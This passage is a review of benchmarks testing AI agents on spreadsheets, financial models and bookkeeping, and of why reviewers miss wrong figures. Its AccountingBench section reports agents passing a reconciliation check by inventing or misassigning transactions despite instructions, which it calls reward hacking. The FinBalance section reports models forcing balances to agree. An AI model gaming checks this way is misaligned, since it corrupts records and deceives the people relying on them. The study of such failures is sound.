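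The low scores for complex aggregation all come from one question about companies' median ratio of debt to earnings. Each model answered it once for each of 23 files. The top three models together were right in 23 of 69 attempts, and the best model was right in 11 of 23. To find the median, a model has to divide debt by earnings for every company, sort the results and pick the middle one. A spreadsheet program does this instantly, but these models had no code or calculator and had to do it in text.

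The researchers also gave the models each spreadsheet as plain text, with commas between the cells and no row numbers, colors or borders. In some files, only a blank line or a heading separated one fund from the next, which probably explains why counting the companies in a fund was so much harder than looking up a value. Ravnik and colleagues did not separate errors caused by this format from errors in arithmetic, so it isn't clear how much of the drop from 94% to 33% is due to arithmetic.

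The scoring was also lenient. A number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the right answer, so $103 million would pass for $100 million. A list could pass with eight of the ten correct companies, and its order didn't count, even when the question asked for a sorted list. The share of exactly correct answers is therefore probably below 82.4%. Ravnik and colleagues themselves warn that a 5% error in a valuation could misrepresent millions.

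They propose having the model find the numbers and an ordinary program do the calculations. (Microsoft likewise advises against using Excel's COPILOT function, which sends a request to a language model, for calculations.) Their results offer some support for this, since four of the five best models made no errors when asked for the value of a named company at purchase. But a program can only calculate with the numbers the model gives it, and finding all the right ones in a real workbook is harder than looking up one company.

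### Requests from professionals

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a test in which the agents did have tools for running code. Professionals in 13 fields wrote its 70 requests about 58 Excel workbooks and 12 plain-text tables. Each agent could run Python, open the file in a spreadsheet program and work for up to an hour. Most requests were short, and 58 of the 70 never mentioned a tab or sheet, so the agent had to work out where to look.

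An expert wrote a checklist for each task, with about 11 criteria on average. Some criteria concern single facts. In more than half of the tasks, the answer is a set of items, so one criterion requires every item in the set and another forbids anything else. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each agent tried each task five times, and its score on that task was the percentage of attempts that passed. Its overall score is the average over all 70 tasks.

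By this standard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. The median of the 20 configurations was 19.3%. The results date from September 2026, so they include recent models but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

A failed attempt may contain mostly correct numbers. If an agent had an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, it would meet all 11 and pass only about 40% of the time (0.92^11 ≈ 0.40). This shows how a 38% pass rate can come from mostly correct answers. It doesn't estimate how many criteria Gemini 4 Argon met, because real errors aren't independent, and overlooking one tab can cause an agent to miss several criteria at once.

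The choice of tasks also kept the scores low. Each task's author started from work that AI models had already failed at. The test is useful for comparing models on hard requests, but it can't show how often an agent fails on ordinary ones. Only six of the 70 tasks are about finance and investing, and others are about construction, healthcare or manufacturing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show how much the tasks and scoring matter. It had the best score on FinSheet-Bench, 82.4%, but scored about 10% on GDP.xlsx, 28 points below Gemini 4 Argon.

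### Six tenancies out of nine

One of the public tasks is to make a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". Rent rises when a discount ends, and a break clause lets a tenant leave early. Nine tenancies meet one condition or the other.

Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, listed six of the qualifying tenancies and none that didn't qualify. It found every tenancy with a discount about to end and correctly stated all the estimated rental values in dollars. It missed the three tenancies that qualify only because of a break clause. Those clauses are on a separate tab named "BreakClauses", where a filter hides one of the three rows. The filter can't be the main cause of the failure, because the other two rows are visible.

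A tie-out of this answer would find nothing wrong, because all six tenancies it lists are in the workbook. To find the omission, the reviewer would have to list every qualifying tenancy in the workbook and check that the answer includes it.

An omission can also turn correct figures into a wrong total. Suppose each of the nine tenancies paid $100,000 a year. A manager who added up the rows in the table would conclude that $600,000 of rent was about to change or at risk, when the real amount was $900,000.

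Garre and colleagues analyzed three other failed attempts, and in each the agent also overlooked something in the file. GPT-6 Astra listed only three of eight survey codes, though it gave the right values for those three. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the number of a real equipment cabinet, but the request was for a different one, which was identified only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet. This error is similar to misattributing a figure.

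In the fourth case, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. It added that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab identified the responsible party and showed that only one of the products was cleared. Abstaining is usually the safe choice, but a statement that the source lacks some information can be wrong, so it needs checking just as a figure does.

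None of the four answers contained an invented item. But the researchers chose these answers as examples, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of failure is.

### Building a model from scratch

In finance, a *model* is often a workbook that calculates a result, such as a company's value, from a set of assumptions. (These are called "workbooks" below to avoid confusion with AI models.) An agent makes many more decisions when building a workbook than when answering a question about one, and an error in one formula can spread to thousands of others.

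*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) graded such workbooks on accuracy, formulas and formatting. Scores fell as tasks got harder. The best agent on easy tasks scored 92.4 out of 100, while the best on medium-hard tasks scored 72.6.

A stricter successor, MBABench-2.0, followed in October 2026. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 agents on 101 tasks each and estimates that the longest task would take an experienced person 33 hours. The agents received the inputs, the instructions, a list of questions to answer and a house style guide.

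To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and break very few of 128 other rules. Some rules are serious, such as requiring formulas to still work when the dates change, and others are minor, such as requiring numbers to be aligned to the right. The top agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

That figure is a poor measure of whether the numbers are right. When only the answers are judged, the top agent succeeded on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% of the hardest ones. The best agents solved most of the easy tasks. Even this measure is strict, since one task has 130 questions and an agent that got 129 of them right would fail it. An answer also counts as wrong if the agent typed in a number, even the correct one, where there should have been a formula.

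Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task, because its workbook had a fixed ten-year timeline and broke when important inputs changed a lot.

The same model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored much higher on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), where it ranked first in October 2026 with an accuracy of 76.67%. The two tests have different tasks and scoring, so the gap between 76.67% and 16% doesn't mean that either result is wrong. Poeltl and colleagues did not test any people, so it isn't known how often a trained analyst would pass by their rules.

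### Two errors with numbers

The task with 130 questions requires a daily forecast of a company's finances over ten years, followed by a valuation. Poeltl and colleagues use it to explain how simple steps can go wrong.

Suppose the company has a cost of $100 a day, which comes to $36,500 a year. An agent that needs monthly figures might divide the annual cost by 12:

| Period | Days | Cost at $100 a day | Cost spread evenly | Error |
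|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 31 | $3,100.00 | $3,041.67 | −$58.33 |
| February | 28 | $2,800.00 | $3,041.67 | +$241.67 |
| April | 30 | $3,000.00 | $3,041.67 | +$41.67 |
| Full year | 365 | $36,500.00 | $36,500.00 | $0.00 |

Dividing the annual cost by 12 makes every monthly cost a miscalculation, and February's is almost 9% too high. The errors cancel out over the year, so a reviewer who compared only the annual totals would miss them. Dividing by 12 would be a reasonable shortcut in many workbooks, but it is an error here because the instructions call for monthly figures that add up from the daily ones.

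The second example concerns the date of a valuation. Money due in the future is worth less than the same amount today, so analysts *discount* it. At a rate of 10% a year, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. Excel's NPV function adds up a series of discounted payments, and here it gives the company's value on December 31, 2026. The task requires the value on July 20, 2027, 201 days later.

Suppose the function returns $80 million, the rate is 10% and no payments fall between the two dates. The value then has to grow for 201 days:

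$80 million × 1.10^(201/365) ≈ $84.3 million

An agent that skips this step will report December's value, $80 million, for July, and the result will be about 5% too low. A reader would have no reason to suspect this misattributed figure from the number alone.

### What the agents got wrong

Those two errors are illustrations, and Poeltl and colleagues don't report how many agents made them. Some errors they did observe were much larger. On the same task, seven agents answered $933.6 million to a question about share capital when the correct answer was $26.4 million. They gave the total balance, but the question was about the cash flow. Because so many agents made the same mistake, the wording of the question may be partly to blame, although the researchers had revised their instructions to remove ambiguity.

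They looked at every attempt with a wrong answer and sorted the causes into five groups:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Wrong implementation | 11% | Including 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
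| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

Misreading accounted for 44% of the failures, a wrong method or a missing check for 41%, and an unusable or incomplete workbook for 15%. None of the five groups is for invented numbers, which is good evidence that fabrication was not a major cause of failure. It may still have happened, because an agent that made up an input could have been counted in one of these groups. The grading rules include a separate check that each workbook starts from the values supplied.

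The task also gave agents little reason to invent anything, because the input workbook contained the assumptions they needed. A real analyst often has to find some of them. An agent that lacked next year's inflation rate might well guess it, as models do when a form requires an answer that the source doesn't contain.

The causes of wrong answers differed between stronger and weaker agents. Among the stronger agents, which ran on Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of the attempts with wrong answers, and errors in building or delivering the workbook for 13%. Among the others, which ran on models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, the shares were 52% and 47%. So stronger agents mostly build the workbook they intend to, but it may not be what the user asked for. Their workbooks are complete and tidy, which makes a wrong answer harder to notice.

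### Right answers and reassuring checks

Checking only the final number can also miss a mistake in the method. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, a Claude agent had to add up a company's earnings over the last four quarters. Its formula covered the wrong four quarters, but the quarterly figures were so close together that the answer was still right.

Suppose a company earned $10 million in each of five quarters. Any four consecutive quarters add up to $40 million, so a formula meant to total the latest four gives the right answer even if it starts one quarter too early. If earnings rise to $14 million in the sixth quarter, the correct total becomes $44 million, but the unchanged formula still gives $40 million. Checking the figures in the first report would not have revealed the error that makes the second one wrong.

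In another task, an agent calculated the results of a trading simulation outside Excel and pasted them into more than 1,000 rows. The results were correct, but the workbook contained no formulas, so a reviewer would have to redo the simulation to confirm them. The results also would not update if someone changed an assumption, so they could become out of date.

Most agents add their own checks, usually with a cell on the front page that shows whether all of them passed. Poeltl and colleagues found that dozens of these summary cells could display "OK" while a check was broken. In one workbook by Grok 4.6, the formula covered 24 cells and displayed "OK" if none of them contained the word "FAIL". But when a check breaks, Excel displays an error code such as #VALUE! instead, so the formula would display "OK" even if 20 checks passed and four broke.

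Other checks could not show whether a forecast was sensible. GPT-6 Astra forecast several items by averaging their values over the past five years, then checked that each forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those values. An average always lies within that range, so the check could at most have caught a typing error in the formula.

Fable 5.1 did somewhat better. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, it often compared its results with outside benchmarks or stated ranges, but it sometimes derived those ranges from the workbook's own inputs.

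### Finding errors in existing workbooks

An agent could also review a workbook somebody else built. People overlook many errors in spreadsheets, so even an imperfect agent might help. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review with 100 workbooks in which finance experts had planted errors. The workbooks averaged 21 sheets, and the instructions didn't reveal what or where the errors were.

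Claude Opus 4.6 did best but fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are low partly because every cell in the finished workbook had to match the experts' version, including cells that were already right. Opus 4.6 corrected about half of the cells that needed changing. That could be useful to a reviewer, but only if they treat its changes as suggestions and don't assume it has found every error.

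Its success depended on the type of error:

| Planted error | Target cells that Opus 4.6 corrected |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign, such as a cost entered as income | 86.6% |
| Mismatched units | 45.0% |
| Double counting, such as adding a subtotal to the items it already includes | 40.3% |
| Average taken over the wrong cells | 27.3% |
| Formula that displays an error code | 18.4% |

The last row is surprising because error codes are the easiest errors to see, but they can be harder to repair. If a formula has lost its link to another sheet, the agent has to work out which cell it used to refer to.

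The researchers used another AI agent to analyze Opus 4.6's failed attempts across the whole benchmark, which also covers building workbooks and charts. The most common causes of failure were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to fill in the missing parts of a bank's workbook. It wrote textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but they referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the target cells were correct.

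The same mistake in Northfield's accounts would be easy to miss. The correct operating margin is 60 / 480 = 12.5%. If the formula pointed one row too high, it would divide operating expenses by revenue and give 108 / 480 = 22.5%. Both are believable margins, and the cell would still be labeled "operating margin".

The 12% result is probably out of date, because Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. Newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have been tested on GDP.xlsx, MBABench-2.0 or both, but neither test measures how well an agent finds planted errors.

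## Closing a company's books: entries chosen to make balances agree

The agents in these spreadsheet tests mostly worked with figures that other people had recorded. A company can also have an agent keep its *ledger*, the record of its transactions. The startup Digits says it uses generative AI to "automate the entire accounting process", according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). Errors in a ledger are especially hard to catch because later summaries are based on it. If an agent enters an expense that never happened, a reviewer who traces the figure in a board paper back to the ledger will find that the two match, even though the ledger is wrong.

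### AccountingBench

At the end of each month, a company *closes its books*. Its accountants record any remaining transactions, assign each one to an account (a category such as "cash" or "office supplies") and check the balances against outside records such as bank statements. In July 2025, the accounting software company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tests whether language models can do this work.

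The test used a year of data from a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue. The data came from the business's payment processor, company cards, payroll system and bank, according to a team member's announcement copied on the site's front page. A human accountant's version of the books served as the standard.

Team members gave more details in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, which frontpage has also copied. The models could search the data, run Python and write their own tools. The ledger already held eight months of transactions, which showed how the company categorized its spending. Each month the model started with a fresh context, without the previous month's work, but it could look up its earlier decisions and comments.

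After the first month, the balances from the strongest models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. That implies total balances of roughly $3.3 million, so a 1% error could be as much as $33,000, although the total may have been smaller in the first month.

Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a company that ran a model once might well have done worse.

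Some other models stopped before finishing the month. One forum reader would have preferred to use those, which is reasonable because a manager can spot an unfinished month more easily than a wrong one.

### How the balances came to agree

A ledger and a bank statement rarely match exactly, because some payments are in the ledger but haven't reached the bank yet. In AccountingBench's reconciliation check, the agent had to identify the transactions that accounted for the difference.

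Some agents passed the check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", according to a passage from Penrose's report that a forum reader quoted. Another reader quoted a line from an agent's log: "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." The team had told the models not to game the check. The instruction helped at first, but the models eventually ignored it.

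Suppose a small company's ledger shows $51,200 in the bank at the end of March, but the bank statement shows $50,000. The $1,200 difference exists because the agent recorded one customer's payment twice, which made both cash and revenue $1,200 too high. The agent could respond in three ways:

| | Delete the duplicate | List an old payment as still on its way to the bank | Invent an expense |
|---|---|---|---|
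| Cash in the ledger | $50,000 | $51,200 | $50,000 |
| Cash on the bank statement | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Payments listed as on their way | $0 | $1,200 | $0 |
| Reconciliation check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Revenue | Correct | $1,200 too high | $1,200 too high |
| Expenses | Correct | Correct | $1,200 too high |
| Profit | Correct | $1,200 too high | Correct |

Only the first response fixes the books. In the second, the agent lists a real $1,200 payment as still on its way in March, although it reached the bank in February. This is a misattributed figure, because the amount is real but belongs to another month. In the third, the agent fabricates a $1,200 purchase of office supplies. The false expense cancels out the false revenue, so cash and profit are both correct, and a manager who looked only at those two numbers would find nothing wrong.

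The check can't distinguish between these responses because it tests only whether the total is right, and many sets of transactions can produce the same total. A ledger with 200 transactions contains about 1.3 million groups of three. If their sums were spread evenly across the million possible amounts between $0 and $10,000, an average of 1.3 groups would match any given difference to the cent. For groups of four, the average would be about 65. An agent that can run code could find a match quickly, so an exact match is weak evidence if the agent went looking for one. A better check would also test each listed payment, for instance by looking for it on earlier bank statements.

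A team member described the errors as closer to *reward hacking* than to pure hallucination. Reward hacking means meeting a measure of success without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The invented entries are still fabricated figures, but they have a more specific cause than a model's guess at next year's revenue, because the agent can determine exactly which amount will let it continue.

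Penrose's report claimed that a human accountant would never behave this way. Some forum readers disagreed, saying that bookkeepers often add "plug entries" to make accounts balance. But a careful bookkeeper can put the $1,200 in an account for unexplained differences, where a colleague will see that it still needs investigating. The agents in Penrose's examples gave the difference a false explanation, so a colleague would see no reason to investigate.

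### Errors that enter later months

In the example, if the agent listed the old payment in March as on its way to the bank, that payment won't appear on April's statement, so the $1,200 gap will return and the agent will need another explanation. If the agent instead invented an expense, April will show no gap, and the false entry will look like any other record.

A false entry could also lead to more false entries. The models' prompt included an instruction to follow the patterns of earlier months when categorizing transactions, which is sensible when the earlier entries are right. But an agent that finds a false entry for $1,200 of office supplies in March might expect a similar purchase in April.

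The team described a feedback loop in which wrong balances led to more errors. In one case, a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models tended to respond to such problems by doing nothing or by making a quick first pass without removing duplicates, which made the next month even harder. After a tool failed two or three times, Claude also tended to abandon it for the rest of the session, even when Claude could have fixed it.

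The final error of more than 15% also suggests that the monthly errors grew later in the year. Twelve errors of 1% would add up to only about 12%, even if they all went in the same direction.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in long data-analysis tasks. The share of failures that were of types specific to long tasks ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The most common of these was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from an earlier step.

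It isn't clear how much of the half-million-dollar error came from invented or unrelated entries. Some of the mistakes were more ordinary. For instance, Claude recorded the cost of hosting the company's software as a software subscription. Hosting counts toward the cost of goods sold, so this mistake overstates gross margin. It doesn't change the cash balance, so a bank reconciliation can't reveal it.

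AccountingBench also covers only one company, and Penrose has a commercial interest in the subject. The agents' own logs are good evidence that capable models sometimes fake a reconciliation, but the 15% figure is a much weaker guide to what would happen at another company.

### Balance sheets that disagree with their own entries

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of work on a larger scale, but with synthetic companies and one period at a time. A model received a company's opening balances along with invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents, some of which were irrelevant and included as distractions. It had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a *balance sheet*, the statement of what a company owns and owes.

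The researchers scored each balance sheet the model reported against the correct one. They also used a program to build a balance sheet from the model's own entries and scored that against the correct one too. If a company starts with $10,000 in cash and the entries add $3,000 and subtract $1,000, the program calculates $12,000, so a reported balance of $12,500 doesn't match the entries.

These are the results for the 480 bundles that had a correct balance sheet:

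| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet built from entries correct | Entries written, as a share of the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

DeepSeek's entries led to the right balance sheet almost half the time, but the model reported the right one in only about one case in 15. Ordinary accounting software would remove most of this gap, because it adds up the entries itself. The second column is therefore a better guide to how the models would do in practice, but the best score there is still only 54.8%. The scoring was strict, since one wrong section made the whole balance sheet count as wrong.

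Agreement between the entries and the balance sheet doesn't show that either is right. GPT-5's two scores are almost equal, but more than half of its balance sheets were wrong. Grok's scores are also close, partly because it left many entries out of both.

The models also had trouble citing the right evidence. In a smaller set of bundles, 52% of Gemini's entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A reviewer who followed those citations could not confirm a correct entry. Stronger instructions about citations lowered the rate of wrong citations by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing every irrelevant document lowered it by 26.4 points.

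### When a model should refuse to reconcile

Another 230 bundles contained a deliberate contradiction. In one, a customer paid no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate had expired and the customer should have been charged 8.25%. The right response was to identify the problem and not produce a balance sheet. Across all six models, 80% of attempts flagged a problem, and 72% also identified it correctly.

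Tumpati and colleagues then gave three of the models feedback. A program compared the reported balance sheet with the one built from the model's entries and returned any mismatch, for example that current assets were $2,800 lower than the entries implied. The model could then revise its answer once, which raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points.

But the same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. The reporting rate fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. This part of the test had only 23 contradictory bundles, so those drops amount to about three, four and 12 bundles. Gemini's drop could easily be due to chance, but Haiku's is too large to dismiss.

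The researchers think the feedback pushed models toward making the numbers agree when they should have reconsidered the documents. This resembles what happened in AccountingBench, although Penrose's models had to pass a check, while these models only received a list of differences. A company that adds such a check should therefore also give the agent a way to report that the documents can't be reconciled, and make sure the agent uses it.

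### Later models

Nobody seems to have rerun AccountingBench or FinBalance with models from late 2026. FinBalance's results were already dated when they came out, because it tested mostly small or older models and ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort.

In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026), a software developer, reports a better result from an informal test. Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a year's accounts for a small software business with about $20,000 in revenue. It asked several questions, including what one $300 expense was for, and finished in under six minutes. Its closing cash balance of $2,728.70 matched the real accounts exactly. That is good evidence that the cash was right, but it doesn't show whether Claude put every expense in the right category. The business was also so simple that the test is little evidence of how Claude would handle the accounts of a company with millions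 in revenue.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave nine newer models 160 separate tasks at ten synthetic companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly on all eight attempts. Faulty reasoning caused most of the failures the researchers examined in the top three models, and software designed for accounting agents raised scores by only 1.2 points on average. The test froze each company at the end of one month, so the agents never had to deal with their own earlier mistakes.

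DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) includes newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.2% on the 101 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored 81.2%, one task fewer. DualEntry is also a vendor, and its test doesn't carry a set of books from one month to the next either.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) shows more clearly which errors remain. Its models wrote entries for cryptocurrency transactions, and the best average score was 77.43%. In the best of three attempts, the quantities were right every time and the dollar amounts 97.8% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were missing lines or wrong accounts. If an agent records a $1,200 equipment purchase as an office expense, the entry still balances and the cash still matches the bank, but that month's profit is too low.

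## Why reviewers pass small errors

Companies usually rely on a person to catch wrong figures before a document goes out. But even if a model rarely makes mistakes, a long document will often contain one, and a quick review will probably miss it.

Suppose 1% of the figures a model writes are wrong, and a board paper contains 60 figures. If the errors are independent, the chance that the paper contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

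A busy reviewer might check only ten of the 60 figures. If one figure is wrong, the chance that it is among those ten is one in six. To have a 90% chance of including it, the reviewer would have to check 54. Even if all ten are correct, there is still a 39% chance that at least one of the other 50 is wrong.

Checking all 60 helps more, but people don't notice every error they look at:

| Review | Chance that at least one error remains |
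|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Ten figures, catching every error among them | 39% |
| All 60, catching 31% of errors | 34% |
| All 60, catching 60% of errors | 21% |
| All 60, catching 77% of errors | 13% |

The 31%, 60% and 77% are detection rates from experiments described below.

### Errors in AI-written investment memos

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, measured the error rate per claim and per memo. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters, using official documents such as 10-Ks and earnings releases. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with those documents. It marked a claim as refuted only if a document directly contradicted it.

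| Model | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (in Claude Code) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
| qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

The last column applies the board-paper calculation to each model's averages and isn't from the study. The real rates are lower because errors cluster in some memos, which leaves more memos with none.

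GPT-5.5 had the highest share of refuted claims but the lowest share of memos containing any. Those memos had three refuted claims each on average. About a third of its refuted claims wrongly stated that a company had not disclosed something. For example, one memo on the retailer Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave a 0.8% increase.

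The same memo contains an error that a reader could catch from the memo alone. It lists quarterly net sales of $39.7 billion but building materials sales of $52.8 billion, which is more than the company's total. The building materials figure is evidently for the full year. A reviewer who only checked that each number appeared in a filing would probably find both and approve them.

People reviewed 200 of the claims the program refuted and agreed with it on 188, so most of these errors are real. The number of errors the program missed is less clear. Luo and colleagues also had people review a sample of the claims it verified, but their paper has placeholder letters where those results should be. The program also couldn't resolve 5% to 11% of each model's claims.

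The study doesn't measure how serious the errors were. A memo with one slightly wrong growth rate counts the same as one with the wrong profit figure. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but an error rate of 0.6% per claim would still leave at least one error in about a quarter of memos with 50 independent claims.

### How many spreadsheet errors people find

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviews nine experiments on how well people find errors in spreadsheets, all done before language models could write spreadsheets. The more than 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. They knew they were looking for errors, so a reviewer who expects a document to be correct might well do worse.

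Reviewers catch some errors much more often than others. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and fewer than 60% caught even the simplest. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but didn't find more errors.

Researchers planted the errors in many of these experiments, so the rates might not apply to real mistakes. But *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports a similar result for 97 errors that people made while building spreadsheets, mostly through mistakes in reasoning rather than typing. The 33 inspectors found 56% of the 97 errors.

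Adding reviewers helps less than it would if each person missed errors independently. In an experiment reported in Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students each looked for eight planted errors, then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%. With independent misses, three people together would have caught 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups only pooled errors their members had already found. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, although groups may also have dropped some that a member had found.

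### Checking AI suggestions against company tables

The closest experiment to reviewing an AI-written summary used greenhouse gas emissions figures rather than financial ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations.) The workers had to decide whether the figure was correct.

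The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew exactly which were wrong. Detection depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error in the suggested figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number in the table, but for another year or scope | About 77% |
| Number that broke the definition rules | 31% |

Participants passed about a quarter of the misattributed figures (second row), even though they had only one table to read and both it and the rules were on every screen. One rule, for instance, required a figure to cover the whole company and not just part of it. Participants could find the number in the table and still miss that it broke a rule.

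The experiment also tested three changes to the review process. One required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.

The second was to make the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had no clear effect on later answers. The third was to offer a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, which also had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the participants may already have been doing their best.

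Participants with favorable views of AI missed more errors. This fits *automation bias*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report* as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. But this result is weaker evidence than the experimental ones, because Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random and fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey.

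### When the reviewer is told that drafts are reliable

In a more recent experiment, Lijo (2026, *Counting the Bandages*) tested how AI reviewers, rather than human ones, respond to a false claim about accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Lijo planted one wrong figure in 30% of the drafts.

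The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions said that each lookup took three minutes and that an error reaching the client would mean ten hours (600 minutes) of lost time. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes. If 30% of drafts contained an error, skipping the check would lose 180 minutes on average (0.30 × 600), so checking was worthwhile. If only 3% did, skipping it would lose 18 minutes on average, so a full check wasn't worth the time.

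| | Told 30% (true) | Told 3% (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no lookups | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Briefs that reached the client with a wrong figure | 0% | 22.5% |

The reviewer's choice made sense given what it had been told. Relying on the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the missed errors added 135 minutes per brief under the stated penalty.

Lijo also tried warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then looked nothing up, and a wrong figure still reached the client in 17.5% of briefs. In a separate test with 20 drafts, Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, and the reviewer checked every line.

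The test covers one model whose instructions stated explicit costs, so it is weak evidence about people. It is more relevant to companies that use one model to check another. Still, a manager who tells staff that a tool is almost always right gives them a similar reason to skip the check.

### Six reasons for missing a wrong figure

These experiments help explain why errors get through, but the evidence for some causes is much better than for others:

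| Possible cause | Type of evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-out confirms a number but not its meaning | Experiment on people | Company emissions tables |
| Looking figures up takes effort | Field study and experiments, with mixed results | Accounting and company emissions tables |
| Past accuracy builds trust | Experiments, with mixed results | Diagrams and company emissions tables |
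| The figure has a plausible size and format | Comparison with a related task | Proofreading |
| The figures around it are correct | Individual cases | Earnings summaries and a dashboard |
| The error is below a materiality threshold | Reasoning from how thresholds work | Auditing |

The first cause has the most direct support. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most wrong digits but few violations of the definition rules. A tie-out has the same weakness if the reviewer checks only the number. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a financial example in which an agent calculated one segment's share of Caterpillar's revenue. The agent divided by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%, but the expected method divides by the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. A reviewer could trace both of the agent's inputs to the filing, repeat the division and approve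 the wrong percentage.

Some direct evidence about reviewers' effort comes from a field study in accounting by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie. According to Luo and colleagues, it found that professionals review AI output selectively and concentrate on the parts where the AI signals low confidence. That is a sensible use of limited time if the signals are reliable. But the memos in Luo and colleagues' own study had no such signals, and wrong claims looked the same as right ones. Looking up a figure in a long filing also takes more work than reading the single table that Beck and colleagues provided, so ordinary reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in that study did.

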